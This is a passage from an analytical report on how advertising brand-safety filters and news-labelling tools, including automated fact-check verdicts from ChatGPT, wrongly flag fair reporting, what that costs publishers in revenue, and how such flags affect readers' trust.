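Publishers sell much of their advertising space through automated auctions. An auction starts when a reader opens a page and closes within milliseconds, too quickly to analyse the article. Vendors such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) therefore rate pages in advance (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining brand safety*). They assign each page to categories such as crime or hate speech, usually with a risk level, and store the ratings. When the auction opens, the software that bids for an advertiser looks up the page's address and doesn't bid if the stored rating conflicts with the advertiser's settings.

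Some advertisers add a check after the auction, in which the vendor's code loads with the ad and can hide it. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* (2021) includes a screenshot of the *New York Times* front page in which a picture of clouds has replaced the winning ad.

Advertisers can also list words to avoid. Google accepts up to 1,000 per account, and its *About content suitability* warns that an excluded word keeps ads off related content "even in a different context than you intended".

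DV360, Google's bidding software for large advertisers, lets them skip pages that IAS hasn't rated. A new article may not have a rating yet, so when advertisers use this setting, a breaking story could lose bids in the hours when most people read it.

A flagged article usually still earns some money, because other advertisers can bid. Suppose four advertisers would pay $5, $4, $3 and $2 for a thousand views, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If only the $5 bidder's filter flags the article, the publisher gets $4 and loses 20%. If the three highest bidders' filters flag it, the publisher gets $2 and loses 60%. If only the $2 bidder's filter flags it, the publisher loses nothing. The loss depends on which advertisers' filters flag an article, so a count of flagged articles wouldn't show how much money a publisher lost.

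### The floor and the choices above it

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a group of advertisers, agencies and platforms, published shared definitions for these filters in 2020. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* sets a floor of content that should carry no advertising, such as material that incites hatred against people for their religion. It sorts lawful but sensitive content above the floor into three risk levels, and each advertiser decides how much risk to accept. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining brand suitability* that a page that suits a video game company may be wrong for a toy maker.

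GARM's framework places neutral reporting on violence above its floor, so such reporting can carry advertising. Breaking news about a hate crime is medium risk, the same level as a hate crime in a television drama, and a feature article on the subject is low risk. An advertiser that accepts only low-risk content will therefore not appear beside the first reports of an attack on a mosque, however fair they are, but may appear beside a feature about it a month later.

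GARM had no category for religion or politics as such, but Google has exclusions for both. Its "Religion" exclusion covers customs, places of worship and people in religious attire, and its "Politics" exclusion covers elections and statements by well-known politicians. "News (sensitive)" includes accidents. The report on the eight drownings fits both "Religion" and "News (sensitive)", so a classifier that flagged it would be applying a broad rule correctly.

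According to *Explaining content themes* (Rijo, 2026), these exclusions have mattered more since October 1, 2026, when Google retired most of the older category exclusions in DV360 and directed advertisers to these instead. Google's software decides which pages belong to each theme. Publishers learn of its decisions only indirectly, when they sell fewer ads or get lower prices.

### The $2.8 billion estimate

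The best-known figure for lost revenue is the $2.8 billion that US publishers supposedly lost in 2019 because word lists blocked harmless articles. It comes from CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019). CHEQ, a brand safety company, commissioned the study and carried it out with the University of Baltimore's business school. The company had an interest in the result, since the report attributes the losses to the word lists of "first-generation" vendors and recommends software that takes context into account.

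The calculation rests on three rates:

- Word lists apply to 80% of the ads on premium news sites.
- About 40% of the articles are safe by leading advertisers' guidelines.
- Word lists wrongly block 57% of those safe articles.

Multiplying the rates gives a loss of 18.2% of advertising revenue. The published totals are higher and can be reproduced only by leaving out the 80%.

| Country | Digital news advertising | Published loss | Loss using all three rates | Loss without the 80% |
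|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $12,000m | $2,800m | $2,189m | $2,736m |
| United Kingdom | $989m | $220m | $180m | $225m |
| Japan | $431.5m | $98m | $79m | $98m |
| Australia | $382m | $84m | $70m | $87m |
| All four | $13,803m | $3,202m | $2,518m | $3,147m |

Even $2.2 billion for the United States is probably too high. The method counts a blocked article as earning nothing, although advertisers without the same word list can still buy the space. It also leaves out money that an advertiser moves from a blocked article to another on the same site. More than half of the $12 billion came from consumer magazines, many of which publish little news.

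The estimate also leaves out much of the relevant reporting, because CHEQ counts only neutral or uncontroversial articles as safe. CHEQ considers coverage of several shootings "rightly blocked". A fair report on a war or a religious riot could easily fall into the 60% of articles whose lost revenue the study doesn't count.

The general manager of Reuters Digital still cites the number in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*, though he attributes it to the marketing group Stagwell and suspects that today's losses are higher. Other estimates come from executives' own experience. Joshua Brandau, a former *Los Angeles Times* executive, told The Current that word lists cost up to 12% of revenue from automated sales.

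### What publishers and vendors have measured

Vice Media compared its articles in June 2020 and found that coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests that followed earned 57% less than its other news, as Adalytics reports. Vice blamed blocking by advertisers. Blocking probably explains part of the gap, but a sudden rise in readers can also lower ad prices, because publishers then have more space to sell to the same number of advertisers.

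One unnamed brand's keyword filter blocked 3% of its intended ads on the *New York Times* site in January 2020, 6% in February and about 36% in March, partly because of words related to Covid-19. It also blocked 45% on the *Washington Post* site in March. BuzzFeed first reported these figures, which cover only that brand. Other advertisers may have bought the blocked space.

In 2025, IAS and Reuters tested a typical word list on Reuters articles that IAS's own page-reading software had cleared. The list would have blocked 54% of the news pages but only 4.3% of the lifestyle pages. The blocked lifestyle pages had 13.5% of that section's ad views, so they were more popular than average. IAS did not run any actual campaigns, and its standard for what is safe was its own software, which it sells as a replacement for word lists.

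IAS also says that word lists alone block only 0.25% of the ads that pass through its systems, while Reuters says that most advertisers appear to use long lists. These claims could both be true, because the 0.25% covers every kind of site, including many with no news, and leaves out ads that both a word list and another filter would have blocked. The 54% describes how a typical list would affect Reuters news if every advertiser used one. Neither figure measures the income Reuters lost.

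Earlier vendor tests had similar results. Vice and Oracle found that Oracle's page-level classification rated as safe 93% of the pages a blocklist had marked "unsafe", according to Digiday's *Vice Media Group on the ‘urgent need to reclaim brand safety’*. In another Oracle report, 76% of content that mentioned "coronavirus" met the safety standard but lost bids because of the word.

### Independent tests of the filters

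Some publishers pass vendors' ratings through the reader's browser, where researchers can see them. Smith, Grossman and colleagues collected these ratings for 3,219 articles from 51 popular news sites in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026). Of these articles, 44% had an unsafe rating from at least one of three vendors. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on specialist ones. At least some of the ratings date from September 2024 or later, because one of the articles covers the explosions of Hezbollah's pagers.

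| Vendor | Articles rated | Rated unsafe | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,053 | 22% | 10 |
| DoubleVerify | 1,261 | about 35% | 17 |
| IAS | 1,666 | 54% | 29 |

The table isn't a fair ranking of the vendors because they mostly rated different sites. IAS gives most articles no overall verdict, and the researchers counted an article as unsafe if any IAS category applied, including "Politics" and "Pop Culture". An advertiser who wanted to avoid only hate speech would have blocked far fewer than 54% of the articles.

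The vendors Oracle and IAS gave different overall verdicts on 30% of the 329 articles that only they had rated, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42. Of the 31 articles that at least one of them flagged for hate speech, both flagged only four.

Smith and colleagues had no human labels, so they could measure disagreement between vendors but not a false-positive rate. In the 27 disputed cases, either the vendors meant different things by hate speech or at least one of them was wrong. Reading some of the articles revealed plain errors. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs, and Oracle filed a *New Yorker* article on Black identity under crime. DoubleVerify made the opposite kind of error when it did not flag the pager article, which reported nine deaths, for death and injury.

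Adalytics had found similar disagreement a few years earlier. Oracle's Moat service and its competitor Comscore rated only 58.7% of 25,730 *Wall Street Journal* articles the same way. Moat also flagged an *Economist* article that argued for printing offensive language when it is crucial to a story. The analysis relied on web archives and on guesses about what labels in the pages' code meant. IAS objected that Adalytics had mistaken some other data for advertisers' word lists. That objection doesn't affect the Moat and Comscore comparison, which used plain "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

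### Religious and political words

No published figure appears to show what news sites lose specifically because of religious or political words. The closest evidence on politics comes from Smith and colleagues, whose sample included 186 articles that IAS had labelled "Politics". Oracle had no such category and rated all 84 articles from the political site RealClearPolitics as safe. A political subject may therefore cost a publisher little unless the filter has a politics category or word list and the advertiser uses it.

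None of the three vendors had a category for religion, though DoubleVerify had one for the occult. News about religion would mostly lose ads through their other labels, such as terrorism or hate speech. In the Adalytics data, Moat flagged half of the articles in *The Economist*'s Middle East and Africa section, compared with 21% across the whole site. War and terrorism probably explain much of that gap, but the analysis did not separate out articles about religion.

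CHEQ estimated that advertisers' word lists blocked 73% of neutral or positive articles on LGBTQ news sites, compared with 57% of safe articles in general, because of words such as "lesbian" and "same-sex". A list containing "Muslim" or "Jewish" would presumably have a similar effect on a religious newspaper, but it is unknown how many advertisers use such lists.

### The advertisers' case

Advertisers don't owe any publisher their business, and an airline has good reason to avoid coverage of a crash. Government Communications' *SAFER framework for digital brand safety* sets out where the British government's own advertising may run. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of over 200 decision makers at companies with large advertising budgets, in which more than 80% were concerned about brand safety. They said they would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee that their ads would appear in safe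 surroundings.

On this view, when a toy maker avoids politics and its filter skips an election report, that is not a false positive, because the report is about politics. The filter is wrong only when it goes against the advertiser's wishes, as with the Samsung article.

The argument is weaker for word lists, because their effects are often unintended. In 2019 the chief executive of Hearst UK complained that filters still blocked the word "Manchester", two years after the bombing there. Reuters says some brands added "Paris" to their lists after the Notre-Dame fire of 2019 and ended up avoiding its coverage of the 2024 Olympics.

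### Do ads beside serious news harm brands?

CHEQ also worked with the agency group IPG Mediabrands and others on a well-known 2018 study that supports caution. The study surveyed more than 2,000 consumers. Marketing Dive reported that their intent to associate with a brand was 2.8 times lower when its ads appeared near negative content. But "unsafe" content is a much broader category than fair newspaper reporting, so the study provides little evidence about news.

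In a 2024 American study by Stagwell, which owns advertising agencies, purchase intent was 62% for ads beside news about Donald Trump and 61% for ads beside news about Joe Biden, according to The Current. It was 62% beside entertainment and 64% beside sport. Among younger adults, Stagwell reports 65% for ads beside news on the Middle East conflict and 69% for ads beside sport, a gap it calls minimal.

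A British version surveyed 22,116 adults and tested six ads beside eight kinds of news, including the Middle East, crime and the politicians Nigel Farage and Keir Starmer. The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic* reports that brand results differed by less than three percentage points overall. These large samples make substantial average harm unlikely. But people said what they intended to buy, which may differ from what they do buy, and an average over six ads can hide harm to one brand.

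In a small test, the agency Bountiful Cow ran live campaigns for three clients on four British news sites, with and without brand safety filters. The Media Leader reported that brand lift, the improvement in people's attitudes to a brand, was 40% on pages the filters classed as unsafe and 18% on pages classed as safe. The size of the difference is doubtful because the sample was small and the agency worked with Ozone, an advertising platform that sells space on those sites.

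University experiments suggest that the effect of showing an ad beside a negative image depends on the product. In Terry College of Business' *Making the best of bad vibes*, people were twice as likely to choose a vitamin brand whose ad had appeared beside a negative image. Negative images had the opposite effect for a social media app. The images included photos of garbage, not news, but the result fits the idea that advertisers can reasonably want different settings.

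Together, the experiments give most advertisers little reason to avoid fair reporting on politics or war. But nearly all the tests on news come from companies that sell advertising or advise on it, and none of the tests described here covered religious news.

### Remedies

Software that reads the whole page is the main replacement for word lists. The Reuters test suggests that it would restore many pages, but IAS's software was both the replacement being tested and the standard for judging the results. The study by Smith and colleagues is less encouraging, because all three vendors said they used AI and still disagreed about the same articles. Newer language models won't necessarily do better, since those tested by Zhang, Peng and Loftin flagged too much under a rule about offensive wording. An independent test would need articles that people had already rated. Smith and colleagues call for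 a public set of such articles and a way for publishers to appeal.

News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, has built its own classifier to assess each article's context and its paper's style. Digiday reports an average gain of 10% in how accurately the tool sorts readers by interest, but that figure doesn't measure how many articles regained advertising.

Shorter blocklists are a simpler fix. DoubleVerify has said it wants to use word lists only on pages it hasn't classified yet, according to Digiday. This would stop a word from overriding a whole page's rating, but breaking news could still be blocked by a word until DoubleVerify had rated it. One publishing executive argued that vendors have built their business on blocking and would lose money by changing. No results from the plan appear to be public.

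An advertiser can also approve trusted news sites and accept whatever they report. According to CHEQ, Bank of America committed 30% of its digital budget to news. Google does something similar on YouTube, where videos about war or terrorism can carry ads if they come from authoritative news sources. Digiday's *The ‘reliability and quality’ of news content plays a significant role* covers a study in which 57% of people thought that brands should vet a news source before advertising on it. However, small outlets may never get onto a list of approved sites. One of Google's exclusions, "News (source not featured)", removes news from outlets that don't appear on Google News or YouTube News, which could include a small religious newspaper.

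### The American dispute over ratings

Lists of trusted sites have become a political issue in the United States because an agency that uses one list for many clients can move a lot of money away from a publisher. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor IPG on condition that the merged company not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients can still decide where not to advertise.

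NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, is fighting the FTC's condition on the Omnicom-IPG merger in court because the condition discourages Omnicom from using such ratings. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked appeal judges on October 6, 2026 for an injunction against enforcement. Its lawyer argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones".

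The condition applies to the choice of publishers, so it would not stop a filter from blocking every article about a war, whoever published it. The condition does make trusted lists riskier for Omnicom if they rely on someone else's judgement of a site's reliability.

The industry has also lost GARM, the body that maintained its shared definitions, which closed in August 2024 after a lawsuit from X. Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM* notes that GARM's parent organisation said the allegations had drained its resources. Smith and colleagues think the lack of a common standard may be one reason vendors disagree about the same article.

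## What wrong flags do to readers

When an advertising filter wrongly flags an article, the publisher loses money but readers can still find the article. Other wrong flags may lead a platform to remove or demote a fair report so that readers never see it, or to show it with a warning it doesn't deserve. Warnings are easier to study, because a researcher can show the same headline to two randomly assigned groups and add the warning for only one. Most such experiments test warnings that a story is false, and far fewer test labels for bias.

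### Wrong warnings on true headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, had checked each one. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 unsure.

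Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdicts under the headlines, and a control group saw only the headlines. The share of people who believed the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among those who saw the verdicts (95% interval about 7 to 19). The researchers report no significant drop in belief for the 18 headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false.

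The four headlines were a fifth of the true ones, so the wrong verdicts lowered average belief in true headlines by only about 2.6 points. A tool that is seldom wrong may do little damage to readers' overall picture of the news, but a publisher whose story gets a wrong verdict suffers the full drop in belief for that story.

The estimate is based on four headlines, and the researchers' registered plan did not include this comparison. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but that wouldn't change how readers react to the remaining ones.

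*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, cites Hameleers and Marquart's finding that misinformation labels attached maliciously can make authentic content less credible. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a review, warns that people may blindly trust a flag even when it is inaccurate.

A more recent experiment found a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's labels, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and that group's ratings closely followed the labels. But this test compares different headlines, and people may have doubted the "inaccurate" ones even without the labels. The researchers mention a further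 analysis that supports their conclusion but don't show its figures.

### Wrong labels for bias

Readers can't tell from a headline whether an air strike happened, so a falsehood label is hard for them to check. A bias label is easier to check because they can usually judge from the article whether the reporter has been fair. People who read the whole article might therefore reject a wrong bias label.

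Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023), in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, tested whether bias labels change how people see neutral news. Each of 394 Americans read one neutral article, about Abraham Lincoln's assassin, seaweed on Florida's beaches or mortgage rates, labelled left-leaning, right-leaning or centre, or not labelled at all. The wrong labels did not change how biased people thought the article was. People rated the wrong labels as less accurate than the correct one, at about 4.3 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale.

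This is the main evidence that readers can resist a wrong flag, but it is limited. The analysis covered 352 people, about 88 per label. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would miss an effect as large as the one in the ChatGPT experiment about three times in ten, and would usually miss a much smaller one. The topics were uncontroversial, and a reader might find a "biased" label more believable on a report about a mosque than on one about seaweed. Every label also described the source as "very credible", which may have offset the suggestion of bias.

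People who see only a headline have less information to judge it by. Hoq and colleagues showed one group the left and right labels from Ground News, a service that rates political slant, and showed another group the same labels swapped. With the correct labels, people found headlines from their own side more credible. With the swapped labels, that advantage shrank or reversed, so at least some participants judged the headlines by their labels.

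Highlighting individual words may be more persuasive than labelling a whole article, because it appears to show the evidence. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six kinds of indicator in an experiment with 214 Americans, who read short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Those who saw biased words highlighted thought the statements slightly more biased than the control group did. Across the experiment, the more biased a statement seemed, the less people trusted it (correlation −0.61) and the less willing they were to share it (−0.24).

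People experienced in labelling media bias chose the highlighted words, so these were not wrong flags. If a wrong highlight also makes a statement seem more biased, it will probably lower trust too. But the correlation doesn't prove this, because people may call a statement biased when they already distrust it.

Another indicator, a row of up to six shields, based half its score on the outlet's political rating, so even a neutral sentence from a strongly left- or right-wing outlet would lose shields. People who saw the shields were the least willing to share, averaging −2.21 on a scale from −3 to 3, against −1.67 for people who saw no indicator. With about 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

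In *Enhancing Media Literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge whether 23 news sentences were biased. One group saw yellow highlights on the sentences that experts had labelled biased, another saw them on the sentences that a RoBERTa model had flagged, rightly or wrongly, and a third saw none. The model had an F1 of 0.81 on the collection the sentences came from, so it probably misclassified about four of the 23.

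People who saw the model's highlights agreed with the experts less often than people who saw the experts' highlights. The gap was 0.29 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Some people in the first group may have followed the model's mistakes, but the second group also had the advantage of seeing the experts' answers.

All three groups then judged 23 new sentences without highlights. The group that had seen the model's highlights did no worse than the group that hadn't, so the model's errors don't seem to have taught people to find bias where there was none. The researchers didn't analyse the neutral sentences that the model had wrongly highlighted, which would have shown directly how readers respond to a false positive.

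### Warnings about news in general

A platform or app can also warn readers about news in general, which casts doubt on neutral reporting too. Facebook did this in 2017, when it put tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, tested a similar general warning on 2,994 American participants, who rated the accuracy of three true and six false political headlines on a four-point scale. The warning lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points and of false ones by 0.08. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, so the warning apparently made people a little more sceptical of both true and false headlines.

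Tags on individual false headlines worked better. A "Disputed" tag cut the share of people who believed a false headline was accurate from 29% to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag cut it to 16%. Neither tag measurably reduced belief in the true headlines shown alongside.

The general warning also did less harm when people saw these tags. The published estimates imply that it lowered ratings of true headlines by only 0.03 points among people who saw "Disputed" tags, and didn't lower them at all among those who saw "Rated false" tags. Only the "Rated false" result differs significantly from the result without tags. Perhaps people who could see which headlines were doubtful had less reason to suspect the rest.

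The researchers measured small losses on true headlines, 0.12 standard deviations, minutes after the warning. But a general warning reaches everyone who opens the app, while a wrong flag affects only one article.

### Readers' politics and religion

Readers' political loyalties seem to affect how they respond to a label more when it names a political side than when it rates accuracy. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, people tended to accept Ground News labels that suited their politics and discount others, while ChatGPT's feedback had similar effects across the political spectrum. DeVerna and colleagues found little evidence that a headline's political slant changed the main effects of ChatGPT's verdicts.

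Bruchmann and colleagues found that liberals rated a neutral article as less credible when it had a right-leaning label than when it had no label, while labels had no significant effect on conservatives. The evidence is weak because the overall effect of labels among liberals narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. If the difference is real, a wrong label could drive away one part of a publisher's audience without affecting the rest, and an average over all readers would understate the harm.

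Who issues the warning can matter too. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on content moderation, reports that people trusted fact-checkers' warnings more than machine-generated ones. In the ChatGPT experiment, fact checks by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's did not. That may change as people get used to relying on chatbots for news.

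None of these experiments appears to have tested religious news or compared readers by faith. The effect on religious readers could be stronger or weaker. Readers of a Catholic newspaper might dismiss a "biased" label from a technology company as hostile, while outsiders who know little about Catholicism might believe it.

### Reports that readers never see

When a platform removes a report, its readers usually don't know that anything is missing, so they can't complain or describe the loss in a survey. Evidence of the loss has to come from the platform or the publisher.

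Meta's old rule on "shaheed", under which it removed news reports, is the strongest indication that one language community lost more than others. Arabic speakers would have borne most of that loss, but Meta's admission doesn't show how many of the removed posts were news. To compare languages fairly, we would need to know what share of neutral news a platform wrongly removes in each language and how many people would otherwise have seen it.

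A warning can also reduce an article's reach even if the article stays up. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) reports that people were less inclined to comment on posts with a generic automated warning, and apparently less inclined to share them, but no less inclined to like them. On a platform that promotes posts with many comments and shares, a wrong warning could therefore keep an article from reaching people who never saw the warning.

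Other results on sharing are mixed. Clayton and colleagues found that neither of their tags measurably changed how willing people were to share a headline. Both experiments asked people what they would do, and real behaviour may differ.

Wrongful removals may also affect what publishers post next. Meta didn't mention its slur list in its notices to the Turkish outlets. An editor who doesn't know which phrase to avoid might stop posting videos of political confrontations, and readers would then miss stories that no classifier had flagged. This is an inference from the notices, and only surveys of editors before and after removals could show how often it happens.

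Some people leave a platform over moderation they consider unfair. *SoK* describes many right-wing users moving to platforms with fewer restrictions, such as Parler and Gab, citing censorship. They were reacting to bans and fact-checks in general, many of which may have been justified, so this doesn't measure the effect of wrong flags. But readers who leave also stop seeing the accurate news on the platform they left.

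### What missed prejudice costs readers

If a platform stopped flagging posts to avoid wrong flags, readers would see all the prejudice that its classifiers now catch. Removing hateful content can have lasting benefits. *SoK* cites research finding that after Reddit banned two hateful forums, their users posted far less hate speech.

Warnings on some posts may also lead people to assume that the rest have passed a check. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Clayton and colleagues found no clear sign of it, but their experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size earlier work had reported. If the effect extends to labels for prejudice, a hateful article that a classifier misses would look more respectable because others were flagged, and may do more harm.

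Whether a classifier does readers more good than harm depends on how much each kind of flag matters as well as on how many there are. Flagging is worthwhile if:

Harm prevented by an average right flag ÷ harm caused by an average wrong flag > wrong flags ÷ right flags

In the invented example used earlier, the classifier made 11 wrong flags for every right one on religion articles, 4.4 on politics and 1.1 on other subjects. It could therefore be worth using on sports news but not on religion.

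The experiments give only a rough idea of the left side of this comparison. A correct "Disputed" tag reduced belief in a false headline by 10 points, and ChatGPT's wrong verdicts reduced belief in true ones by about 13. If flags for prejudice worked similarly and only belief mattered, the ratio would be close to one, and flagging religion articles would do far more harm than good. But an article that calls Muslims vermin can also frighten Muslim readers and encourage people who already hate them, and someone may reasonably consider that much worse than undeserved doubt about a planning report. The answer also depends on what follows the flag, since deleting a fair article harms readers more than adding a small label.

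The same readers can be harmed when a classifier flags fair reporting and when it misses abuse. The classifier that Davani and colleagues trained on Gab posts made more errors of both kinds on posts about negatively stereotyped groups. Raising the threshold for flagging would restore some fair reporting about these groups, but it would also expose their members to more abuse.
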